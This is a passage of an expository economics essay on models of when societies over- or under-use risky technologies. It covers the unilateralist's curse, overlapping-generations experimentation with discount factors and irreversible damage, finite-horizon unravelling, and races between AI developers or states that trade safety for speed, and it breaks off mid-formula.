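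Careful reasoning helps these players because they all want the same thing. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical players cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all follow is also an equilibrium, so none of them has reason to depart from it. Pitsuwan's generations have conflicting interests, and they pre-empt because they reason correctly about what the next generation will do, so better judgement would not stop them.

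### Is unilateral action usually harmful?

Armstrong's 2016 reply accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions often contain the problem. Any large city might have the money to inject sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, but it is hard to imagine one doing so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Sometimes it is even better for people to act on optimistic estimates. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, because the later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs.

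On this view, the curse matters most where nobody will catch the mistake later. Armstrong's main examples are very rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. One case he discusses is gain-of-function research on flu viruses. He says the researchers defended their work with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, methods designed for ordinary research. Armstrong sees no reason to think those methods suit a small risk of a pandemic, though they may work well for a project whose worst outcome is a wasted grant.

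Another objection is that mavericks who defied their contemporaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse, by encouraging more of it, brought it closer to the right level.

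A critical post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, claims that this is still true. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, so a general rule against acting alone would slow progress further. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. These are strong cases against a general rule of conformity but weak evidence about catastrophic technologies. Schindler and Tubman opposed people with very different values, whereas the curse concerns players who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. And if Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, the harm would have been small and easy to reverse.

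The post allows for special caution in areas such as weapons technology, where it says the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. That is reasonable for nuclear weapons but less convincing for a new kind of virus experiment, where experts disagree about how large the danger is.

### When one player can stop everyone

If any one player can block an action, the unilateralist's curse leads to under-use. Suppose five players must all agree before anyone may use a technology that would do more good than harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. At least one will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may come from a sincere but mistaken view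 of the common good.

Whether the error is to use a technology too soon or too late therefore depends on who can act and who can block. The same experiment may need approval from several bodies within one country, any of which can stop it, while other countries remain free to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that relying on national laws may just move the curse to the international level, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

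The more independent the reviewers' mistakes are, the less serious this problem is. Suppose each of five countries requires three reviewers to approve an experiment, and each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one country allows a harmful experiment is then about 0.5%, and at least one country will almost always allow a useful experiment. But if the three reviewers in each country rely on the same assessment and make the same mistakes, they are no better than one reviewer, and the chance that some country allows the harmful experiment goes back to 41%.

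## How the discount rate decides between too much use and too little

In Pitsuwan's game, successive generations can settle on any cut-off within a range, which is 0.32 to 0.53 in the running example when δ = 0.5. We can tell whether they use the technology too much or too little by comparing their cut-off with the planner's, which depends far more on the discount factor than theirs does.

### The planner's cut-off

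The planner faces the same choice as the single user who lives forever, except that an accident now does damage of 2, one for each living generation, for the same benefit. With that change, the value of using a dangerous technology until the first accident is

L = −(2λ − s)/(1 − δ + δλ),

and the planner uses the technology up to a belief of

(s/λ) × (δλ + 1 − δ)/(δs + 2(1 − δ)).

This is the single user's formula with a 2 in the denominator. It gives 0.20 at δ = 0, which is half the short-run cut-off of 0.40, and approaches 1 as δ approaches 1.

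The cut-off rises so steeply because early generations bear the losses from testing the technology, while later ones benefit. At a belief of 0.45, the planner expects a net loss of 0.25 in the first period and 0.07 in the second. From the third period on, it expects gains that start at 0.02 and grow towards 0.11, because by then, if the technology is dangerous, people have probably found out and stopped using it. The discounted sum of these amounts is a loss of 0.26 with δ = 0.5 and a gain of 0.45 with δ = 0.9.

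### Where the optimum falls in the range

The table compares the planner's cut-off with the equilibrium range.

| Discount factor δ | Planner's cut-off | Equilibrium range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.32 to 0.53 | Every equilibrium over-uses |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.62 | One equilibrium is optimal |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.28 to 0.73 | One equilibrium is optimal |
| 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.78 | Every equilibrium under-uses |

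When δ is low, information hardly matters, and the shared loss determines the result. The young ignore the damage to the old, so even the most cautious equilibrium involves too much use. When δ is high, the planner wants the test because the information benefits all later generations, but a young generation, however patient, considers only its own lifetime. Fear that the next generation will use the technology anyway can raise the young generation's cut-off to at most 0.80 in this example, while the planner's cut-off keeps rising with δ.

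Pitsuwan proves that an optimal equilibrium exists for discount factors between these extremes. In the running example, his formulas put the limits at 0.607 and 0.961. Within this band, the short-run cut-off itself is optimal at

δ = 1/(1 + λ − s),

or 0.77. Below that value, the optimal equilibrium is one in which generations hold back for fear of encouraging their successors. Above it, the optimal equilibrium is one in which they pre-empt. At δ = 0.9, for instance, a generation with a belief of 0.55 uses the technology only because it expects the next one to do so, and this selfish reasoning happens to produce the test that the planner wants.

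An optimal equilibrium exists, but people may not play it. If they use the short-run cut-off, which Pitsuwan considers arguably the most likely, they over-use the technology when δ is below 0.77 and under-use it when δ is above that.

The band can also be very narrow. Suppose accidents are ten times rarer and ten times more damaging, so that a dangerous technology has an accident chance of 0.05 and does damage of 10 to each person. An optimal equilibrium then exists only for δ between 0.968 and 0.974. One period without an accident is now such weak evidence about the danger that a generation can barely influence the next, and the equilibrium range shrinks to about 0.39 to 0.42, while the planner's cut-off still moves from 0.20 to 1 as δ rises. Self-interest would therefore match the optimum only by luck when catastrophes are rare and very large. A larger benefit widens the band. If s is at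 least λ(1 − λ), or 0.25 in the running example, the upper limit on δ disappears, because pre-emption alone can then make very patient generations use the technology at almost any belief.

### Whose patience?

In these formulas, δ is both the weight that a young generation gives to its own old age and the weight that the planner gives to people born later. The two weights need not be equal, since the first describes how people behave and the second is largely an ethical judgement.

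The generations' patience and the planner's patience are easy to separate, because the equilibrium range depends only on the generations' δ and the optimum depends only on the planner's.

| | Planner's δ = 0.5, cut-off 0.27 | Planner's δ = 0.9, cut-off 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Generations' δ = 0.5, range 0.32 to 0.53 | Every equilibrium over-uses | Every equilibrium under-uses |
| Generations' δ = 0.9, range 0.28 to 0.73 | Every equilibrium over-uses, though the best only just | One equilibrium is optimal |

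In the top row, the generations behave identically in both columns, but over-use becomes under-use because the planner's standard changes. Greater patience among the generations widens the range on both sides of 0.40 without shifting it, so it affects whether an optimal equilibrium exists but not which error is more likely. When the generations' δ is 0.5, an optimal equilibrium exists only if the planner's δ is between 0.64 and 0.88.

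One could object that a planner who respects people's preferences should also respect how little they care about their own old age. Such a planner would discount each generation's later damage at that generation's own rate. With 0.5 for the generations and 0.9 for the planner, optimal use would rise from 0.58 to 0.66, making the under-use worse.

Converting these factors into yearly rates shows how much the verdict depends on the planner's judgement. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that macroeconomic models usually discount the future at about 5% a year, while a meta-analysis of experiments puts adults' average rate at about 33%. If one period in Pitsuwan's model lasts 30 years, people who discount at 33% a year give almost no weight to their old age, and the equilibrium range shrinks to the short-run cut-off of 0.40. A planner who discounts at 5% has a δ of 0.23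 and a cut-off of 0.22, and would conclude that these people use the technology far too much. A planner who discounts at 0.1%, perhaps because it considers a person's date of birth morally irrelevant, has a cut-off of 0.81 and would conclude that they use it far too little. The verdict changes from too much use to too little when the planner's rate falls below about 0.9% a year. The cut-offs and this threshold depend on the example's numbers and on the length of a period, but whatever those are, two economists could agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about which mistake people are making.

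### Damage that outlasts the generation that caused it

All of this assumes that the damage from an accident ends after one period. If it is irreversible, the planner counts a loss of 2 in every later period, and its cut-off becomes

(s/λ) × (δλ + 1 − δ)/(δs + 2).

This falls as δ rises, for the same reason as the single user's cut-off did. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.10.

The generations become more careful too, but only up to a point. A generation that causes an accident when young now suffers for two periods instead of one, and everything that happens after its death still costs it nothing. Pitsuwan shows that the equilibrium range then runs from

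max{s/(λ(1 + δ(2 − λ))), (s/λ)(1 − λ)/(1 + δ − s)} to s/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))).

At δ = 0.9, this is 0.17 to 0.28, so even the most cautious equilibrium is well above the optimum.

Suppose the belief is 0.15. A young generation expects to gain 0.02 over its lifetime by using the technology, even after allowing for the risk that a success will encourage the next generation. The planner, adding up the effects on everybody, expects a loss of 0.97.

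This over-use does not depend on the numbers in the example. Pitsuwan does not say so, but it follows from his formulas. The lowest equilibrium cut-off is at least s/(λ(1 + δ(2 − λ))), so every equilibrium over-uses if the planner's cut-off is below that value, that is, if

(1 − δ(1 − λ))(1 + δ(2 − λ)) < 2 + δs.

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives 1 + δ − δ²(1 − λ)(2 − λ). This is at most 1 + δ, and so at most 2, while the right-hand side is above 2 whenever δ is positive. If δ is zero, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 2. The inequality therefore holds for every discount factor, accident chance and benefit that the model allows.

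The result also holds despite the objection about the two kinds of patience, as long as the planner is at least as patient as the generations. A more patient planner has a lower cut-off, which widens the gap. A very impatient planner facing patient generations might find them careful enough, but it is hard to think of a reason to give future people less weight than people give to their own old age.

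The answer can change more than once between these two cases. The next table keeps δ at 0.9 for everybody and varies how long the damage lasts.

| Periods of damage | Planner's cut-off | Equilibrium range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.28 to 0.73 | One equilibrium is optimal |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.28 | Every equilibrium under-uses |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.28 | One equilibrium is optimal |
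| 10 | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.28 | Every equilibrium over-uses |
| For ever | 0.10 | 0.17 to 0.28 | Every equilibrium over-uses |

The equilibrium range drops once the damage lasts two periods, because pre-emption then disappears. Longer-lasting damage doesn't move the range again, since nobody lives long enough to suffer a third period. The planner's cut-off starts above the new range but falls a little with each further period of damage. It passes through the range and, in this example, falls below it when the damage lasts eight periods.

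People who care a great deal about the distant future should therefore worry that society is too slow to try a technology if its accidents are recoverable, and too quick to try it if they are not.

### When danger makes people impatient

So far, δ has been a fixed number. Growiec and Prettner argue that the risk of extinction itself lowers it. They set aside every other reason for impatience and ask how much weight people should give to a future that they may not live to see. Let M be the chance per period that humanity dies out, and m the chance that a particular person dies in a period that humanity survives. A purely selfish person then has a discount factor of

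(1 − M)(1 − m),

because both kinds of death end that person's consumption. A planner for a population of constant size has a discount factor of 1 − M, because a newborn takes the place of everyone who dies. So does the head of a family who values descendants' consumption as highly as their own. Reproduction insures against individual deaths but not against extinction.

This is one reason the generations' δ might differ from the planner's. If M is 0.10 and m is 0.44, the selfish person's discount factor is 0.5 and the planner's is 0.9. With these factors, the technology is used too little in every equilibrium when the damage is temporary. More altruism towards descendants would narrow the gap between the two factors.

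The paradox in their title concerns M. When people learn that extinction is more likely than they thought, both factors fall, and everybody becomes less willing to give up consumption now for benefits later. Preventing extinction is an investment in the future, so the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner think this may help explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics or making advanced AI safe.

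In Pitsuwan's model, this effect depends on how long the damage lasts. The extinction risk must come from another source, such as an asteroid or a different technology, because the formulas already count the risk from the technology itself. If a planner with δ = 0.9 learns of a further 10% chance per period that humanity will die out for unrelated reasons, its discount factor falls to 0.81. When accidents do temporary damage, the planner's cut-off then falls from 0.58 to 0.44, because fewer people will be around to use the results of a test. When they do irreversible damage, it rises from 0.10 to 0.11, because there is less of a future to damage. The paradox therefore appears only in the irreversible case, where it is weak.

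Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe a measure will lower the risk of extinction can approve it and become more patient at the same time. This exception is broader than it sounds, since nobody would pay for a preventive measure without believing it lowers the risk. Their model also doesn't include a decision about prevention. They derive the discount factors and infer from these what people would do.

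The value of the measure depends heavily on whether it works for one period or permanently. If each period of survival is worth 1 and M stays at 0.10, surviving the current period is worth 10 on average, so cutting this period's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.1. If M is 0.01 in all later periods, the same cut is worth 1. Growiec and Prettner describe this pattern. But a measure that permanently lowers M to 0.01 raises the expected number of future periods to 99, from 9 if M was 0.10 and from 1 if it was 0.50. The gain is therefore slightly larger where the danger was greater. The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* similarly argues that permanently reducing the risk to a given level is worth about the same however high it was before, but adds that a high starting risk would take much more effort to bring down.

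### Plans that later decision-makers revise

A planner whose discount factor changes over time will abandon its own plan. Louise Guillouet and David Martimort have studied whether this gives society a reason to restrict its future choices, and their answer has changed.

In the model, a single decision-maker chooses how much to use a technology at each moment. Once total past use passes a tipping point, an irreversible catastrophe becomes more likely. If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, use declines as the total approaches it. Each unit of use moves the total the same distance toward the tipping point, so an impatient decision-maker prefers to take the largest amounts first. Once the total has passed the tipping point, further use adds nothing to the danger, and the decision-maker returns to the level of use that is best in the short run.

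The difficulty arises when nobody can tell whether the total has passed the tipping point. The decision-maker then discounts the future partly for the chance of not surviving to enjoy it, and that chance changes over time. Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, argued that this leads the decision-maker to keep revising the plan and to choose more use than it had intended. They interpreted the precautionary principle as a cap on use that cannot be changed for a set period, like the four-year ban on genetically modified crops that Switzerland voted for in 2017. Such a cap could serve as a commitment, and they found it worthwhile when the total is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on.

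Two years later, in *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. They showed that the decision-maker can carry out the best plan without long-term commitment, and that committing in advance to a rule based only on the total, which is how they now interpreted the precautionary principle, would keep use too low. In another version of the paper, they describe the loss from this kind of excessive caution as minor. In the latest version, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) find that a rule based only on the total can achieve the optimum after all, because on the best path society can infer from the total how long it has survived and therefore what it should believe.

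The later papers seem right that a decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule needs no cap. Suppose there is a 0.40 chance that the total has already passed the tipping point, in which case catastrophe strikes with a chance of 0.5 per period. The chance of surviving one period is 0.80, and the chance of surviving two is 0.70. Considering survival alone, the decision-maker therefore gives the second period 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, of the weight of the first. After one quiet period, the chance that the total has passed the tipping point falls to 0.25, and the chance of surviving the next period is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, which is again 0.875. The discount rate changes over time, but exactly as expected by the decision-maker, who therefore has no reason to revise the plan.

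The problem returns if new officials take over and do not learn from the past. An official who ignores the quiet period starts again from 0.40 and gives the next period a weight of 0.80 instead of 0.875. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, study a long line of such officials, each of whom takes office with the same fixed belief about whether the tipping point has already been passed. They suggest that poor institutional memory, or the need to please voters with distorted beliefs, could produce this behaviour.

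They find that a temporary cap on early use can improve on what these officials would do when the officials are too pessimistic. The reason is the fatalism in Liski and Salanié's model: an official who thinks the tipping point is probably behind us sees little to gain from restraint. Guillouet and Martimort prove that a cap is the right correction if the tipping point, supposing it still lies ahead, is either very near or very far away. If officials are too optimistic, society may do better with a minimum level of early use.

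The case for a precautionary cap in this work therefore now rests on officials forgetting the evidence from their predecessors' survival, rather than on impatience itself. The paper supports this claim about government behavior with theory alone. If it is true, such forgetting is an additional cause of over-use, one that can arise without rivals or losses that fall on others.

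## What a known end date does to the equilibria

In the generations game so far, there has always been a next generation, so each young generation has had to guess what its successor will do. Pitsuwan also considers a version in which everybody knows which generation is the last. The range of equilibrium cut-offs then shrinks to a single value, the short-run cut-off s/λ.

### Working back from the last generation

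The proof uses backward induction, solving the last generation's decision first and then working back to the earlier ones. The last generation has no successor, so its expected payoff from using the technology is s − pλ. It uses the technology when its belief p is at most s/λ and abstains otherwise. Earlier generations' choices affect its decision only through the belief it inherits.

Now take any earlier generation and suppose that the next one will use the cut-off s/λ.

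- If p is at most s/λ, the next generation will use the technology unless there is an accident first. The best reply is then to use it at beliefs up to s/(λ(1 − δλ)). This is higher than s/λ, so the generation uses it.
- If p is above s/λ, but an accident-free use would bring it down to s/λ or below, the next generation will use the technology only after such a use. The best reply is then to use it only at beliefs up to s/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))). This is lower than s/λ, so the generation abstains.
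- If p would stay above s/λ even after an accident-free use, the next generation will abstain either way. The generation then weighs only its own benefit against its own expected damage, and abstains.

With a known end date, every generation follows the cut-off s/λ. The last generation uses it, so the one before it does too, and so on back to the first, however many generations there are. Allowing strategies to depend on who did what doesn't change this, because each generation's best choice depends only on the belief. The one exception is when the belief is exactly s/λ, which leaves the last generation indifferent.

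The argument also works for permanent damage if the last generation lives to suffer it in old age. The single cut-off is then s/(λ(1 + δ)), or 0.21 in the running example with δ = 0.9. That is still about twice the planner's cut-off of 0.10 in the endless game.

### Three generations

Suppose the running example has three generations and δ = 0.5. The table gives the expected lifetime payoffs of a generation that inherits a belief just below or just above 0.40.

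| Generation | Belief 0.38: use | Belief 0.38: abstain | Belief 0.42: use | Belief 0.42: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (last) | 0.0100 | 0 | −0.0100 | 0 |
| Second | −0.0375 | −0.0950 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| First | −0.0375 | −0.0950 | −0.0625 | 0 |

At a belief of 0.38, the third generation gains slightly by using the technology. The second therefore faces a risk in old age whatever it does, and loses less if it takes the benefit while young. The first is in the same position, so all three use the technology until there is an accident.

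At a belief of 0.42, the third generation abstains. If the second generation used the technology without an accident, the belief would fall to 0.27 and the third would use it too. The second would then expect a small loss while young and a larger one in old age, so it abstains, and so does the first.

In the endless game with δ = 0.5, a generation with a belief of 0.38 or 0.42 could either use the technology or refrain. A generation at 0.42 could use it because it expected the next generation to do so, and that generation expected the same of its successor. An end date breaks this chain because the last generation has no successor whose use it might fear. Restraint at 0.38 also fails, because the last generation has no successor to encourage.

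### How close is the prisoner's dilemma?

Pitsuwan compares this result with the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play forever, the threat of later defection can make cooperation an equilibrium. If they play a known number of rounds, they defect in the last one because nobody can punish them afterwards. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

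In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found this disturbing because people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of the game. One response is that people treat even a game with a fixed end as endless. Benoît and Krishna attribute this view to Rubinstein and reject it in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), pointing out that a model of an endless game gives little reason to expect the change in behaviour that experimenters typically see near the end.

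The comparison with Pitsuwan's game is loose. Cooperation between the prisoners depends on punishment in later rounds, but each generation moves only once, so it plays no later rounds in which others could punish it. The next generation can harm it in old age, but does so because of the belief it inherits, not as punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players also lose when cooperation breaks down, whereas here some of the generations gain. If all three generations use the technology starting from a belief of 0.38, the first expects to lose 0.0375, but the second and third expect to gain because others have tested it before them.

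### The planner has an end date too

A unique equilibrium can still be inefficient. Compared with what the planner would choose in the game with no end date, a cut-off of 0.40 leads to too much use of the technology at δ = 0.5 and too little at δ = 0.9.

But a planner who faces the same end date has fewer later periods in which to use what a test reveals. Adding up Pitsuwan's expected payoffs for each period gives the cut-off for a planner with n periods left:

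sA/(sA + (2λ − s)B).

Here A is the sum 1 + δ + δ² + … with n terms, and B is the same sum with δ(1 − λ) in place of δ. A harmless technology brings benefits in all n periods, while a dangerous one brings losses only until its first accident.

| Periods left | Planner's cut-off, δ = 0.5 | Planner's cut-off, δ = 0.9 | Generations' cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
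| 6 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| No end | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

With δ = 0.9, the generations under-use the technology only if at least seven periods remain when it arrives. If fewer remain, they over-use it, so the three generations in the example over-use it at both discount factors.

This assumes that the information becomes worthless at the end date, as it would if a better technology were due to replace this one. If only a research programme ends and others can still use its results, the last row is the better standard.

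### When more than one equilibrium survives

The end date makes the equilibrium unique, but the value s/λ also depends on the accident chance staying constant. In Pitsuwan's two-generation examples, where the accident chance changes, the first generation still pre-empts or holds back, even though both generations know the second is the last.

Backward induction also needs the last round to have only one equilibrium. Suppose instead that it has two, one worth 2 more to each player than the other, and that a player could gain 1 by cheating in the round before. The players can agree to play the better equilibrium if nobody cheats and the worse one otherwise. If they are patient, nobody gains by cheating, and the threat is credible because both outcomes are equilibria. Benoit and Krishna (1985) showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, with enough rounds, threats of this kind can support almost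 any average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) identifies exactly when this works. At least one player must have two different equilibrium payoffs. Threats against that player must then make it possible to reward or punish another, and so on until every player can be rewarded or punished.

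Pitsuwan's last generation has one best choice at every belief except 0.40, so it offers no such threat. Rivals who act at the same time may have more than one equilibrium in the final period. Suppose two laboratories share the loss from an accident, and a second accident in the same period adds no damage because the same virus has escaped twice. At a belief of 0.45 in the final period, a laboratory that expects the other to abstain would lose 0.025 by using the technology, so it abstains too. If it expects the other to use the technology, it would lose 0.225 by abstaining but only 0.1375 by using it too. Both laboratories abstaining is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both using the technology.

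Benoit and Krishna's theorem shows that a game with a known end date can have more than one equilibrium. The theorem doesn't fully cover this example, because the game can change from one period to the next as the belief changes.

### Small doubts and small mistakes

Kreps and colleagues explained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by adding a small doubt about one player. Suppose that, in each round, players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player −1. The first player thinks there is a 10% chance that the second can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. By Kreps and colleagues' formula, even a rational second player will imitate tit for tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain, because defecting earlier would reveal that this player is rational and end cooperation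 for good. The limit is the same in a game of 100 rounds as in one of 10,000, and Kreps and colleagues say the true figure may be much lower.

The doubt has to be of the right kind. If it concerns only one player's payoffs in a single round, both players still defect throughout. But Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a suitably chosen doubt can support almost any outcome. Benoît and Krishna later found that a single such doubt can support all of these outcomes, even if it arises only near the end. They suggest calling it a doubt about "senility" rather than irrationality. Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly in an experiment, described in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and reported that it seems to predict behaviour well.

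Small doubts have much less effect on Pitsuwan's generations, because a player who acts once has no reputation to protect. Suppose each generation thinks there is a chance q that the next one is reckless and will use the technology at any belief until there is an accident. At a belief of 0.42 with δ = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.105q from abstaining and 0.0625 from using the technology, so pre-emption is better than abstaining only if q is at least about 0.60. In the running example, pre-emption is never better at a belief above 0.40 unless q exceeds one half.

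Another way out of the paradox is to let players settle for slightly less than their best reply. Radner proposed this in 1980 for firms that limit their output to keep prices up. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (reprinted 2009), he shows that such firms can sustain a cartel for any given length of time if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms. In *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (2008), Fudenberg and Levine proved more generally that the equilibria of endless games are limits of near-equilibria of long finite ones, with the tolerated loss shrinking as the games get longer.

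This is partly because the loss from a mistake in the last round is small when averaged over a long game. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) proposes a stricter test, which measures the loss at the moment the player makes the mistake.

A generation that makes only one decision cannot average a loss over many periods. If every generation ignores gains of up to 0.01, each can choose freely at beliefs between 0.38 and 0.42. Outside that band, its behaviour is unchanged, however many generations there are. Restoring the whole range at δ = 0.5 would require generations to ignore a gain of 0.067, a third of the technology's benefit.

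### An end date that nobody knows

An uncertain end date has a much larger effect on the generations than either of these. It works like discounting, as an unrelated risk of extinction does. If the game has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each period, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.81. The equilibrium range is then 0.28 to 0.67, only slightly narrower than the 0.28 to 0.73 of the endless game.

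If the chance of continuing falls towards zero, however, any cut-off other than 0.40 eventually stops being a best reply, and backward induction rules it out in earlier periods too. If δ times the chance of continuing instead falls towards 0.5, cut-offs between 0.32 and 0.53 remain equilibria.

A repeated game with no fixed last round can unravel just as a finite one does, depending on the payoffs. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, the chance of another round of a prisoner's dilemma gradually falls towards one half. Constant defection is the only equilibrium if a lone defector gets 5, but almost any outcome is possible if a lone defector gets 4 and that chance falls slowly enough.

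In the prisoner's dilemma, even slight uncertainty about when the game ends can restore cooperation. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, this can happen even when players know the number of rounds to within one and are very likely to know it exactly, as long as the number is not common knowledge. But that result concerns Nash equilibria, which may rely on threats that players would not carry out.

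### What kind of ending is it?

Few dangerous technologies have a known end date. The closest cases are a funding programme that closes on a fixed day or an industry under a firm order to shut down. Even then, the result applies only if nobody expects an extension and nobody else can take over the technology. If there is a 10% chance of an extension each time the end date arrives, generations with δ = 0.9 can again settle on any cut-off from 0.38 to 0.42.

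Much more often, players have short careers in a game that continues without them. A minister in a final term and a laboratory director close to retirement both know when they will leave, but they also know that somebody will replace them, so backward induction has no last player to start from. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, shows that such players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods they share are long enough. This model fits organizations whose members work together for many years. In Benoît and Krishna's version, players receive especially good outcomes late in life, but only if nobody has cheated, so even the old have something to lose. Pitsuwan's model fits officials who make one major decision. Each generation decides once and overlaps with its successor for one period, which leaves no room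 for such rewards.

Some games can end only in catastrophe. If an accident with an engineered virus could kill everybody, the players know that the game may end, but not when, and the chance depends on what they do. If the technology is harmless, the game never ends. Unravelling in an endless game requires the chance of continuing to fall, but here that chance rises with each accident-free use. Knowing that a catastrophe could end the game is therefore no reason to expect players to settle on the short-run cut-off.

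## Races in which the leader gains and everyone bears the risk

In most of the games described so far, players shared losses but did not compete for gains, so laboratory A's benefit from the technology was the same whether or not laboratory B had used it first. In a race, the leader gets more profit or power than the follower, and sometimes gets all of it. Many recent race models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.

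In most race models, the players already know how likely a catastrophe is at each level of caution, so they learn nothing about the danger by using the technology. These are therefore not models of experimentation. Theorists use them to study whether fear of a catastrophe can hold rivals back, and in particular whether a larger catastrophe deters a race more than a smaller one.

### A race decided in one move

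In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) analyse a race in which AI developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed. Each developer wants to finish first and precautions slow it down, so competition leads them to neglect safety.

A simpler example, which is not theirs, shows how the size of the catastrophe affects each developer's choice. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty, and the winner gets a prize of 1. A hasty developer always beats a careful one. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A careful winner is harmless. A hasty winner has a 0.1 probability of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of D on each developer. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

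| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | −0.1D |
| Hasty | 0.9 − 0.1D | 0.45 − 0.1D |

If the rival is hasty, a player bears the expected loss of 0.1D either way, so haste is better by 0.45 however large D is. If the rival is careful, haste is better only when D is less than 4. With D = 2, haste is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both were careful. When D is greater than 4, both being careful is an equilibrium, but so is both being hasty, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.15 when D = 6.

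This result depends on a hasty developer always beating a careful one. If the hasty developer wins only 70% of the time, caution reduces the risk even against a hasty rival, because the careful developer sometimes wins. Haste is then the better reply to a hasty rival only when D is less than 5, so with D = 6 both developers are careful in the only equilibrium. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reports a related pattern in a model of states competing to introduce a dangerous military technology: races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

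They also find that when states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically to win. Overall, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, extend the one-move race by giving each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and putting them into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause doom when it arrives.

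The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

### A race in which waiting brings knowledge

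*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds learning to the race. States can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it less dangerous. As in the earlier example of research before use, they learn by waiting, but they learn how to reduce the danger rather than whether it exists.

Stafford and colleagues find that a state that is behind does not gamble on an unsafe technology to make up ground if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or if the lagging state is not very capable. In those cases, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly adversarial, it may use the technology while still behind. The value of waiting for safer technology therefore depends on how much a state fears what its rival would do with a lead.

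### The argument that size does not matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody. The argument has four premises:

1. The race ends when one player deploys the technology. This leader pays a cost I and, if the technology is safe, receives most of its value V. The follower receives a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero for AGI.
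2. With probability q, the technology causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, including the follower.
3. A player who waits becomes the follower, because the rival deploys instead, with the same probability of catastrophe.
4. Each player deploys if leading pays more than following.

The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)(1 − q)V − qD − I

follower: S(1 − q)V − qD.

Both contain the loss qD, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better when V is above

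I/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)),

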